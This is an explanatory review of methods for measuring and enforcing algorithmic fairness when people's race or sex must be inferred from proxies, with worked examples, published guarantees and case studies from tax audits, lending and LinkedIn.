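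The margin is necessary because chance alone can break the rule. If everyone has a 50% probability of being in either group, the first two people will belong to the same group half the time, no matter who is chosen. Over 100 places, the count for a group will usually be within about five of the expected 50. Mehrotra and Vishnoi prove that the unavoidable overshoot shrinks in proportion to 1/√k and that their algorithm comes close to this limit, so the guarantee is weakest at the top of the list.

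The guarantee rules out nothing for short lists. With 25 places, two groups and a 5% chance of failure, the formula allows an overshoot of more than 25 times the target. In their experiments, Mehrotra and Vishnoi used a much smaller margin, which they describe as a heuristic.

They tested it partly on the same 3,251 chess players whose rankings had gone wrong with inferred labels, this time aiming for equal numbers of white men, white women, non-white men and non-white women. On a scale where 1 is perfectly fair, the algorithm scored about 0.67, compared with 0.61 for three algorithms, including LinkedIn's DetGreedy, that used each player's most likely group. The probabilities were poor, since only 31% of the players estimated to have a more than 75% chance of being non-white men were labelled as such. On image search results for occupations, the new algorithm scored 0.81 and the other three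 at most 0.77.

In a simulation where 40% of the people labelled as the minority and 10% of those labelled as the majority were wrongly labelled, the new algorithm again scored 0.81. The three label-based algorithms scored at most 0.68 under strict fairness targets, worse than the 0.75 for a ranking with no fairness rule. Using probabilities therefore avoids some of the harm that hard labels cause. But a score of 0.67 on the chess list is still far from fair, and merging all non-white players into one group hides errors such as those that hurt Hispanic men.

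### Errors with a pattern

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, drop the assumption that labelling errors are unrelated to decisions. They first bound how unfair a classifier can be if its developer enforces fairness on the noisy group labels as if they were correct. If the labelled groups have the right sizes, a group's true rate can differ from the target by at most the share of that group that is mislabelled.

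This matches the earlier example of 200 applicants, where labels that were right 70% of the time allowed a true gap of up to 60 points. Each group's approval rate could be up to 30 points away from the intended 50%.

Their first remedy, distributionally robust optimisation, requires fairness for every population that differs from a labelled group by no more than the bound. This guarantees fairness for the true groups, but it can be very conservative.

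The second remedy, soft group assignment, uses more information. The developer needs a small extra sample that records both true and inferred group, but it need not include anyone's outcome or other characteristics. From it the developer learns, for example, that 70% of people labelled A\* belong to group a. The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

1. Divide people by label, true outcome and the classifier's decision.
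2. Give each of these cells an unknown share of members of group a. The shares must average to 70% across everyone labelled A\*.
3. Find the shares that would make the classifier look least fair.
4. Adjust the classifier to be fair even under those shares, and repeat.

The method covers errors related to the decision because the shares can differ between approved and rejected people. It assumes only that the error pattern in the small sample also holds in the main dataset. The two groupings can be of different kinds. For example, Wang, Guo and colleagues suggest that country of residence could stand in for the language spoken at home.

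A worst-case method can satisfy its constraint by giving nearly everyone the same answer, which makes it less accurate. If the lender in the example approved only 10 people under each label instead of 50, the worst possible gap between groups a and b would fall from 60 points to 20, and rejecting everyone would bring it to zero.

Wang, Guo and colleagues tested both remedies on the Adult data and on 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan, randomly giving between 10% and 50% of people a wrong group label. Enforcing fairness on the labels alone became less effective as errors rose. Both remedies met the constraints on average at every error rate but were less accurate, and the first generally lost more accuracy than the second. The ideal version of soft assignment has a mathematical guarantee, but it can be too slow to compute and returns a random mixture of classifiers. The practical version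 lacks that guarantee.

### An adversary who chooses the errors

Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2021), in *Fair Classification with Adversarial Perturbations*, assume an adversary who knows the learning algorithm and sees the whole training set. The adversary can choose any people making up a fraction η of that set and assign them any group labels. The model covers deliberate misreporting as well as inference errors too complex to estimate from a sample.

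Their algorithm changes ordinary fair training in two ways. It loosens the fairness target slightly, so that the adversary cannot rule out the best fair classifier. It also requires every labelled group to receive a minimum share of favourable decisions, because a handful of changed labels can transform the apparent approval rate of a group with few approvals. With enough data, the result is very likely to satisfy, to within an arbitrarily small margin:

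- error rate ≤ error rate of the best fair classifier + 2η
- fairness ratio ≥ τ − 8ητ / (λ − 2η)

Here λ is a known lower limit, for every group, on the share of the whole population that belongs to that group and gets a favourable decision from the best fair classifier. If a group makes up 20% of people and that classifier approves half of them, λ can be at most 0.1.

The second guarantee is positive only if η is less than a tenth of λ. With two groups, λ cannot exceed 0.5, so the guarantee gives no protection once the adversary controls 5% of the labels. BIFSG mislabeled 19% of North Carolina voters, which is too many errors for this guarantee to cover, even though they are not malicious.

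No other algorithm could do much better. Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi prove that if λ can be arbitrarily small, then even for a tiny η and a target ratio of 0.8, no algorithm can guarantee both a ratio above 0.5 and an error rate less than 50 points above that of the best fair classifier. When λ has a known minimum, any algorithm with a substantially better fairness guarantee must have much worse accuracy. The proofs use several populations that the adversary can make look identical in the training data. Each population needs a different classifier, so any classifier the algorithm returns is bad for at least one population. These results apply to all but the simplest kinds of model.

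### Why small groups are the easiest to corrupt

Suppose a lender has 10,000 applicants and approves 40% of each group. An adversary changes the group labels of 100 applicants (1%), moving rejected members of the smaller group into the larger one. The table shows how the smaller group's approval rate appears to change, and what ratio the adversarial guarantee would still ensure with a target of 0.8.

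| Size of smaller group | Apparent approval rate after the attack | Guaranteed ratio | Largest shift if the adversary replaces a random 1% of records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 40.8% | 0.44 | 2.0 points |
| 1,000 | 44.4% | none | 9.2 points |
| 200 | 80.0% | none | 33.6 points |

For the group of 200, the same 100 changes make a 40% approval rate look like 80%. An algorithm that equalised the apparent rates would approve fewer members of that group.

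The last column concerns an adversary that cannot choose which records it corrupts but can replace those records entirely, including outcomes. Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023) show in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise* that this adversary can shift a group's approval rate by at most α / ((1 − α)r + α), where α is the share of records replaced and r is the group's share of the population.

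Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, had already proved that such an adversary can force any learning algorithm to be unfair, however much data it has. The unavoidable unfairness is inversely proportional to the size of the rarer group. The adversary can also make the classifier very unfair while keeping it as accurate as possible, so a company that monitored only accuracy might not notice for a long time.

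Blum and colleagues found that, under some fairness constraints, the loss of accuracy from corrupted records can be limited by letting the classifier ignore its own prediction for some people and decide by a weighted coin toss. With 1% of records corrupted, the loss is then on the order of 1% if approval rates must be equal, and on the order of 10% if only true positive rates must be equal. For equalized odds, the loss can still be large however few records are corrupted.

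Random decisions help limit accuracy loss because small groups contain few people. Shifting the approval rate of a group of 200 by 33.6 points changes 67 decisions out of 10,000. But this result limits only the loss of accuracy. The classifier treats the groups equally in the corrupted data, but the small group's true approval rate could still be far from the other group's. A lender might also struggle to explain to an applicant that the decision was made at random.

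Attacks on real algorithms have been milder than the theory allows. Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi simulated 1,000 people for whom an ordinary classifier was already almost perfectly accurate and met the fairness target. After an adversary changed 5% of the group labels, the method designed for random errors corrected for a disparity that did not exist, and its accuracy fell to 80%. The method designed for adversarial errors stayed above 99%. On the COMPAS data, with 3.5% of labels changed, the adversarial-error method raised the fairness ratio from 0.80 to 0.91 or 0.92 and lowered accuracy from 67% to about 60%. Under one of the two attacks, an older method designed for random errors reached a higher ratio of 0.97, at 57% accuracy.

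The risk grows when several organisations train a model together without pooling their data. Some of these systems weight participants' contributions differently to make the model fairer. *Fairis* (2026) argues that a dishonest participant can exploit the weighting rule, and proposes a rule that limits each participant's influence.

### Fourteen classifiers compared

The inventors of most of these methods chose the tests used to evaluate them. *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes* (Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson, 2023) makes a broader comparison of 14 classifiers: two with no fairness goal, seven fair classifiers that assume the labels are correct, three noise-tolerant ones and two that do not use the protected attribute.

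The four tasks were to predict whether low-income Californians had public health insurance, whether Californians had a job, whether applicants got into law school, and whether diabetes patients returned to hospital. The researchers flipped each person's recorded sex with a probability between 10% and 90%, trained every classifier on the altered data, and measured fairness using true sex. They repeated each test ten times.

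Four classifiers did consistently well:

- **Sample reweighting**, an ordinary method, gives more or less weight to each combination of group and outcome so that the groups are balanced before training.
- **Exponentiated gradient reduction**, also ordinary, turns the fairness rule into a series of penalties for particular mistakes.
- **Private learning**, a noise-tolerant method, treats the labels as if someone had scrambled them at random to protect privacy.
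- **Adversarially reweighted learning** never sees sex. A second model looks for regions of the data where the classifier makes many errors, and training gives those people more weight.

The other two noise-tolerant classifiers, the remedies of Wang, Guo and colleagues, had poor accuracy on every dataset. Worst-case methods give up accuracy for caution, and here the loss was large. The fairness of soft group assignment also varied from run to run, even without added errors. The comparison left out the corrected constraints of Celis, Huang and colleagues because the published code did not support the fairness measure used.

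### How far this answers the ranking results

The comparison looks much more encouraging than the experiments in which inferred labels made fair rankings unfair, partly because the algorithms use the labels differently. Most fair classifiers use them only in training, where one wrong label among thousands has little effect. A re-ranking algorithm uses them to fill particular positions in the ranking, so a single error can matter. The two fair classifiers in the comparison that also use labels when making decisions were the least fair, but they were unfair even without added errors.

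The test was also easy because it flipped everyone's sex label with the same probability, whereas proxy errors fall mostly on particular people, such as Black residents of rich neighbourhoods or women who took a husband's surname. It had only two groups. Two of the four datasets, law school admissions and diabetes, had little unfairness to correct, since classifiers with no fairness goal already came close to equal odds on them.

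At a 50% error rate, the labels contain no information about anyone's sex, so they cannot explain why most of the classifiers still came close to equal odds. The tasks probably required little correction once a classifier gave little weight to sex, so the results are weak evidence that a method tolerates label errors on tasks where it needs the labels.

The fairness measure can also hide a disparity. It is

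[(FPR for women − FPR for men) + (TPR for women − TPR for men)] / 2

where FPR and TPR are the false positive and true positive rates. Suppose a classifier has a true positive rate of 85% for men and 75% for women, and a false positive rate of 25% for men and 35% for women. It is worse for women in both respects, but the score is (10 − 10) / 2 = 0, which counts as perfectly fair. Averaging the absolute values of the two differences would have caught the problem.

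Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson are cautious about methods that don't use the protected attribute. One such method, adversarially reweighted learning, did not reach equal odds on the employment data, and a developer cannot tell whether it will work on a new task without testing it on some true demographic data.

For rankings, a similar approach is to add randomness. *Fairness in Ranking* (2024) notes that a list balanced by age and sex may still be unbalanced by housing status, which the algorithm did not consider. Randomly perturbing the list tended to improve balance on such attributes, and the method compared well with DetConstSort when the fairness constraints contained errors. Random changes cannot target a particular group, so they help less when a group starts far down the list.

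### Newer tests

Results since 2025 are mixed, and *FairSplit* (2026) gives the clearest example of a fair classifier failing under random errors. Without any fairness rule, the gap between groups in a set of celebrity photographs was 52.8 points. The FairSplit method cut it to about 18 points with correct labels, but only to 28.3 points when 10% of the labels were wrong. When 30% were wrong, the gap was 53.1 points, so the method did not reduce it. Wrong labels did more damage than missing ones, which suggests that developers training a method like this one should leave people unlabelled when their group is in doubt. This advice does not apply to measuring disparities, where leaving out hard cases can bias the result.

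*Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025) found the same decline in other existing methods, which became less fair on three datasets as the share of random errors in group labels rose. A new noise-tolerant method remained fairer than these methods at every error rate. Fairness here means that a model that scores people separates good cases from bad ones equally well in every group. Each result averages only three runs.

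Methods designed for noisy group labels do not always outperform ordinary fair classifiers. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) flipped the recorded sex in 20% of the training examples from the Adult dataset and repeated the test 100 times. The new robust method's results were statistically indistinguishable from those of an older fair classifier that assumes the labels are correct.

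All three of these tests flipped labels at random. *Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime* (2023) is closer to practice because it used a model to infer the missing attributes, then enforced fairness only on the people whose inferred attributes were most certain. It also found that classifiers with no fairness rule tended to be fairer on datasets where the protected attribute was hard to infer. If a person's other data reveal little about their group, a classifier has less information to discriminate with, and a developer has less need for a proxy. Race in the United States is more troublesome because names and addresses are informative enough for a lender's model to pick up racial differences, but not for a proxy to label everyone correctly.

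## Correcting for proxy error, or collecting real demographic data

An organisation that avoids proxy errors by not inferring race cannot detect racial disparities in data that do not record race. For example, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not ask taxpayers their race or use race to choose whom to audit, so its own records could not reveal a racial gap. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) inferred race from names and addresses and estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

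### Race and tax audits

The study covered about 148 million tax returns for 2014, of which the IRS audited about 780,000. Elzayn and colleagues used BIFSG to estimate the probability that the main filer on each return was Black. They estimated the gap in audit rates at 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points, which is large given that the IRS audited only about 0.5% of returns.

The gap was widest among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a benefit for low- and middle-income workers, at 2.0 to 2.9 points, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 points among everyone else. The main programme for auditing EITC claimants is automated and looks for people who claimed too much in credits.

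The researchers used the results of random audits to simulate other ways of choosing whom to audit. Choosing audits to find the most unpaid tax in total would have meant auditing Black claimants less often than others, because the claimants who underreported most were disproportionately non-Black people with business income. The disparity therefore came largely from a policy choice, which the IRS could change once someone had measured its effect.

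### A lower and an upper estimate

Elzayn and colleagues did not assume that the proxy was accurate enough to give one correct figure. They used two estimators, weighting and a regression of audits on the estimated probability of being Black, and worked out when the true gap must lie between the two results. In large samples, and with accurate probabilities:

weighted gap = D − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] / Var(B)

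regression gap = D + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] / Var(b)

D is the true gap, Y is 1 if the IRS audited the return, B is 1 if the taxpayer is Black, and b is the estimated probability that the taxpayer is Black.

Cov(Y, B | b) is positive if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than other people with the same b. This is plausible because names and addresses don't fully capture family structure. Black taxpayers are less often married, and unmarried claimants probably face more audits. Cov(Y, b | B) is positive if, among taxpayers of the same race, those with a higher b face more audits. This is plausible too, because some research links distinctively Black names to lower incomes, and the IRS audits some low-income groups more. If both are positive, weighting underestimates the gap and the regression overestimates it.

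To check the signs of the two covariances, the researchers matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, which show self-reported race. Both were positive, and data from six other states gave similar results. For people who did not claim the EITC, the check was inconclusive, and their true gap in North Carolina was slightly above the regression estimate, so the upper figure for that group is unreliable.

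The second invented lender shows how the method can fail. It favours group B within each neighbourhood, but members of group A live mostly in the rich area, so the two covariances have opposite signs. Weighting gives a gap of 18.4 points and the regression gives 115, so the true gap of 10 points does not lie between the two estimates.

Elzayn and colleagues cite a 2024 working paper by Derby and others that lends some support to the tax result. It found an audit gap among residents of certain tax-subsidised apartments without relying on the same proxy data.

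### The range of gaps that fit the data

Nathan Kallus, Xiaojie Mao and Angela Zhou asked what an analyst can conclude without assumptions about these covariances. In their setting, one dataset links outcomes to proxies such as surname and address, and another links proxies to race, but no dataset links outcomes to race. Such data generally do not determine a single disparity, according to Xin and colleagues' summary of the result, so Kallus, Mao and Zhou compute the smallest and largest disparities the data allow.

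The second lender approves 73 people in the rich neighbourhood, where 70 applicants belong to group A and 30 to group B. At least 43 of those approved must be from A, since B has only 30 applicants there, and at most 70 can be. In the poor neighbourhood, where A has 30 applicants and B has 70, the lender approves 27 people, and any number of them could be from A. In total, the lender has approved between 43 and 97 of A's 100 applicants, and the rest of its 100 approvals went to B. The gap between A's and B's approval rates could therefore be anything from −14 to +94 points.

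Better proxies narrow this range. If each neighbourhood were 95% one group, with the same number of approvals in each, the range would be 20 points wide instead of 108. But the range stays wide for rare outcomes. Suppose 10% of the people with a certain surname in a certain place are Black, and the IRS audits 0.5% of everyone with that surname there. Anywhere from none to all of the audited people could be Black.

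Elzayn and colleagues found that this method could not rule out either a higher or a lower audit rate for Black taxpayers than for other taxpayers. Their narrower range depends on the signs of covariances, which they checked with the voter data.

### BIRDiE

Other researchers have tried to get a single corrected figure. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) proposed Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation (BIRDiE), which uses surname as an instrument, meaning a variable that is related to race but affects the outcome only through race.

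BIRDiE assumes that among people of the same race in the same place, surname is unrelated to the outcome. For party registration, this means that white voters named Smith and white voters named Thomas in the same area are equally likely to be Democrats. Weighting instead assumes that white and Black voters named Smith in the same area are equally likely to be Democrats. McCartan and colleagues consider the first assumption much more plausible.

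Suppose a neighbourhood's residents are all Black or white and have one of two surnames. 80% of the people with the first surname are Black, as are 20% of the people with the second. If 62% of the first group and 32% of the second are registered Democrats, let x be the share of Black residents who are Democrats and y the share of white residents. Then 0.8x + 0.2y = 0.62 and 0.2x + 0.8y = 0.32, which gives x = 0.72 and y = 0.22, a gap of 50 points. If the two surnames were equally common, weighting each person by their probability of being Black or white would give a gap of only 18 points.

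With real data there are thousands of surnames and only a few racial groups, so there are far more equations than unknowns. Solving them directly can produce impossible answers, such as a negative registration rate. BIRDiE instead fits a statistical model that keeps every rate between 0 and 1:

1. Start with a guess at each race's rate of the outcome.
2. Update each person's BISG probabilities with Bayes' rule, using that person's own outcome.
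3. Recalculate the rates from the updated probabilities, and repeat until they settle.

In the example, a registered Democrat whose surname gives a 50% probability of being Black ends up with a probability of 0.5 × 0.72 / (0.5 × 0.72 + 0.5 × 0.22) = 77%. Weighting with these updated probabilities gives the same answer as BIRDiE. On a million North Carolina voters, BIRDiE came far closer to the true registration gap than weighting with the original probabilities did, and its slowest version took 23 seconds on a laptop.

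BIRDiE can also estimate disparities between similar people, such as the approval gap between Black and white loan applicants who are equally creditworthy. The analyst can run BIRDiE on creditworthiness first, then use the updated probabilities to estimate approval by race at each level of creditworthiness. This requires surname to be unrelated to both creditworthiness and approval among people of the same race who live in the same place.

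### When a surname affects the outcome

Which estimator is better depends on how the decision is made. If a hiring manager reviews anonymous applications, the applicant's surname cannot influence the decision, and BIRDiE's assumption is plausible. If the manager sees names on paper and prefers some to others, the surname directly affects the outcome and the assumption fails. Weighting would then be accurate, provided the proxy included everything the manager saw. McCartan and colleagues proved that weighting and the regression underlying BIRDiE almost always give different answers, so an analyst has to judge which assumption fits the decision.

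BIRDiE's assumption also fails if political campaigns use surnames to choose which voters to contact, or if surnames are associated with differences within a racial category. For example, people with Indian surnames have higher incomes on average than other Asian Americans, so an income gap estimated with a single "Asian" category may be wrong. The researchers suggest sorting surnames by likely national origin and controlling for it. If the estimate barely changes, the assumption is more credible.

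Marriage can also distort BIRDiE's estimates, because many women have a surname that reflects their husband's race. Dasanaike tested several corrections. One replaces the married surname with the maiden name, which some women keep as a middle name. Among women who share a partner's surname, 42% in Louisiana and North Carolina had a middle name that looked like a surname, but only 15% in Florida did. Another correction leaves out the shared surname and infers race from first name and location. This makes individual predictions worse for many women but removes the link between surname and outcome that distorts the estimates. In a nationwide repeat of an earlier turnout study, this correction more than tripled the estimated gap between Asian women and men.

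Even where the assumption holds, the analyst has to choose how finely to model geography. BIRDiE can estimate one set of rates for everyone or separate rates for each county. In Pipal and colleagues' sample, the typical county had fewer than 80 voters. When the proxy used only surnames, the county versions understated the 53-point registration gap by 9 and 12 points. When the proxy included census tracts, every version was within 2.3 points. But even with tracts, letting estimates vary by county raised the error on the 4.3-year age gap from 0.5 to 2.5 years.

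The versions disagreed most when the errors were largest, so an analyst without true race data can run several and distrust the result if they disagree. Agreement does not prove that they are right.

### Fitting the proxy to the population

BIRDiE and weighting both need accurate race probabilities for the people under study. BISG's probabilities are inaccurate for new-car buyers, since Black households made only 6.0% of the financed purchases in 2012 but were 13.0% of all households. If BISG gives a buyer a 50% probability of being Black, correcting for the racial mix of buyers multiplies the odds by (6.0 / 13.0) / (94.0 / 87.0), or 0.43, which lowers the probability to 30%.

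This correction assumes that Black car buyers have the same names and live in the same places as other Black people. They probably don't, since buyers of new cars are richer. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, from November 2025, therefore proposes probabilities that also vary with income.

Its estimator is the regression on probabilities that Elzayn and colleagues used as an upper limit. The paper proves that this regression gives the correct gap if the probabilities are accurate and the proxy's inputs are unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race. BISG's inputs include address, and loan approval often varies by neighbourhood, so the paper also proposes a proxy based on surname alone, which makes the second assumption more plausible but the estimates less precise. BIRDiE handles the same problem by comparing people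 within the same place.

In a test on 2023 mortgage data from Los Angeles, the typical error in the ratio of Black to white approval rates fell from 10.6 percentage points with weighting to 2.2 points. The comparison changed both the estimator and the race probabilities, so it does not show how much each contributed to the improvement. The test was also partly synthetic, since public mortgage data contain no surnames and the researchers presumably had to assign them. If they did so by race alone, the assumption about surnames was guaranteed to hold.

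An organisation with some true race data can also correct the probabilities directly. Elzayn and colleagues did this with their North Carolina match, and the estimated audit gap barely changed.

### Estimating group shares without labels

Measuring demographic disparity requires only each group's share of the approved and rejected people, not anyone's race. Quantification, a branch of machine learning, estimates such shares directly. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (Fabris, Esuli and colleagues, 2021) applied it to measuring fairness.

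They split people by the algorithm's decision and estimate each group's share separately on each side. A simple quantifier counts labels and then corrects the count:

true share = (share labelled B − false-label rate) / (recall − false-label rate)

The false-label rate is the share of group A that the software labels B. The lender with 1,000 applicants approves 560 of 800 people in group A and 100 of 200 in group B. Suppose the software correctly labels 50% of B's approved members but 70% of its rejected ones, as could happen if better-off members live among group A, and mislabels 5% of A. It then labels 78 of the 660 approved people B, and 82 of the 340 rejected people. With the correct recall for approved and for rejected applicants, the formula gives the true counts of 100 approved and 100 rejected members of B. With an average recall of 60%, it gives 82 and 118, and B's approval rate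 appears to be 41% instead of 50%.

The method must learn these error rates from a separate set of people whose group is known. Fabris and colleagues tested six quantification methods under five difficult conditions, including changes in the population after training. They found that these methods measured demographic disparity better than earlier approaches, including weighting and hard labels.

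Two of the methods estimated disparities precisely even though they classified individuals poorly. This is useful because software that accurately infers each person's race can be misused for other purposes.

### LinkedIn's encrypted measurements

LinkedIn limits this danger with encryption. Osoba, He and colleagues (2026), in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, describe how the company combines BISG with the voluntary race survey that about 6% of its US members have answered. A fairness team holds the race data and a product team holds the results of the system under test. They work as follows:

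1. The fairness team randomly changes about 5% of the survey answers, so that nobody can be certain any particular answer is genuine.
2. It combines the answers with BISG probabilities and randomly lowers any probability above 0.825, which makes survey answers hard to distinguish from estimates.
3. Each team encrypts the member IDs with its own key. Applying the two keys in either order gives the same result, so the teams can match their records without reading each other's IDs.
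4. The product team encrypts each member's result. The fairness team multiplies the encrypted results by the race probabilities and adds them up without being able to read them.
5. The product team decrypts only the totals for each racial group, and the system deletes the individual data.

LinkedIn has published results for two of its systems. For a system that ranks members, it compared Black, Hispanic and Native American members with everyone else and found no significant bias in the top six positions. For one that recommends items to them, it found no significant differences in recommendation quality among six racial groups.

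The researchers acknowledge several limits. LinkedIn has not adjusted BISG to its own membership, and it can check the estimates only against survey respondents, who differ systematically from nonrespondents. BISG works only in the United States, and privacy laws exclude residents of some states. The margins of error include sampling variation but not uncertainty in the race estimates. Many members have names and locations that do not indicate a particular group, so they count partly towards every group, which pulls measured disparities towards zero.

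LinkedIn's choice of estimator makes this last problem worse. It uses weighting, but its ranking models presumably use much more than surname and ZIP code, such as work history, so the condition that makes weighting accurate probably does not hold. LinkedIn also reports a disparity only if the groups' confidence intervals do not overlap, but two 95% intervals can overlap slightly even when a direct test would find a significant difference. Both choices make it harder to detect a real gap, so a finding of no significant bias is weak evidence that none exists.

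LinkedIn could improve this without giving up encryption. A regression on the probabilities is also a weighted sum of results, so the same arithmetic could in principle compute it. If its survey answers supported the necessary assumptions, LinkedIn could then report a lower and an upper estimate, as in the tax study.

### Airbnb and Meta

Osoba and colleagues compare their system with two others. Airbnb's Project Lighthouse measures differences in how often guests' booking requests succeed. Meta's Variance Reduction System concerns which users see an ad. Like LinkedIn, it uses BISG.

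| System | Source of race data | Who takes part | Main privacy protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | BISG and a voluntary survey | Two teams inside the company | Encryption, and random changes to survey answers before the calculation |
| Airbnb's Project Lighthouse | Estimates by a third party | An outside organisation helps with the calculation | Each shared record matches several others, so it does not identify one person |
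| Meta's Variance Reduction System | BISG | Outside organisations help with the calculation | Random noise added to the totals |

Osoba and colleagues argue that LinkedIn's approach protects people more than Meta's because it alters each survey answer before anyone uses it, whereas Meta adds noise only to the final totals. The advantage is limited, because with LinkedIn's settings an altered answer can still shift the odds about someone's race by a factor of up to 90. The researchers concede that this is weak protection on its own and rely mainly on encryption and deletion. Altering individual answers also reduces accuracy more than adding the same kind of protection to totals.

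A company that keeps the data and analysis in-house avoids sharing sensitive data, but outsiders cannot check its results against the same data. Behzad and colleagues audited LinkedIn's recruiter search from outside, measuring disparities by gender and race. They had to infer both, and their race labels were much less reliable than their gender labels. Involving an outside organisation can make the results more credible, but it adds another place where data could leak.

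Encryption also takes a lot of staff time. Osoba and colleagues report that testing software shared between two teams cost at least ten times as much as testing comparable software run by one.

### Asking people directly

Where the law lets an organisation ask people directly, self-reported data avoid most of the problems above. The main weakness is that many people do not answer. LinkedIn's 6% would still be a large number of people, but even a larger sample would be biased if those who answer differ from those who don't.

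In the example of 1,000 applicants, the lender approves 70% of group A and 50% of group B. Suppose that approved members of group B are twice as likely to answer a survey as rejected ones, while approved and rejected members of group A are equally likely to answer. Among those who answer, group B's approval rate will be 67%, so the 20-point gap will appear to be about 3 points.

LinkedIn tried to correct for this by estimating which members were likely to answer and adjusting the results accordingly. The adjusted estimates had the right direction, but the researchers abandoned the method because they could not get the size right and would have had to rework the adjustment for each system they tested.

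A self-report survey may be more useful for checking a proxy than for replacing one. It can show how often the proxy is wrong for each group, whether the errors depend on the outcome, and whether BIRDiE's assumption holds. Measuring a recall of about 65% to within three points takes about 970 members of the group, so if the group is 5% of the population, a random survey needs about 19,400 respondents. Non-response affects these checks only if the proxy's error rates differ between people who answer and people who don't.

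### Third parties

Asking people their race or gender is easier if the organisation making the decisions never sees the answers. Fabris and colleagues mention proposals for people to give this information to a trusted third party or share it in encrypted form. A lender could send its decisions to the third party and receive only group totals. That would keep loan officers from using race in a decision, which is the purpose of the US ban on asking.

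The tax study used a similar arrangement. Treasury staff matched taxpayers to voter records behind a firewall, removed information about voting and party, and gave the other researchers anonymised results. They found a unique match for only 47% of records. This could distort the findings if the matched people differed from the rest, though the researchers reweighted the data to resemble the country as a whole.

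Reusing such official records spares people another survey, but it also puts their information to a purpose they may not have expected. North Carolina voters stated their race to register, not to help researchers study tax audits. Others could reuse the same information to cause harm. Osoba and colleagues list the dangers of storing race data: someone may identify individuals from published totals, a company may later use the data to discriminate, regulators may object, and users may lose trust. These harms fall hardest on the groups that the measurement is meant to protect, and the danger grows with the amount of data and how long an organisation keeps it.

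### People who decline to be classified

A proxy does not require anyone's cooperation. LinkedIn estimates race for the 94% of US members who have not stated it, including any who saw the survey and chose not to answer. LinkedIn defends this by saying that it never assigns a member to one group and keeps no estimates after the calculation. This addresses the worry about misuse better than it addresses the objection to being classified at all.

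Fabris and colleagues prefer self-reported labels because assigning an identity to someone else can be harmful in itself. They also warn that any fixed list of categories leaves some people out, which is true of surveys as well as proxies. But surveys are easier to change. In 2024 the US government added a "Middle Eastern or North African" category to its standard for race and ethnicity data, and federal agencies must adopt it by March 2029. A survey can include the new category immediately, but BISG cannot until surname and neighbourhood tables include it.

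A more basic difficulty in the European Union is that its countries do not share a set of demographic categories. Migration status, religion, Roma descent and African descent matter to different degrees in different countries. Osoba and colleagues doubt that a measurement is worth making if the people affected and those in charge do not agree on what it measures.

An organisation could let people opt out of inference as well as the survey. That would respect their choice, but it would bring back the problem of non-response if those who object are treated differently from those who don't. The distortion would be small if few people opted out, but it could be serious if those with most reason to expect discrimination were also the most likely to refuse.
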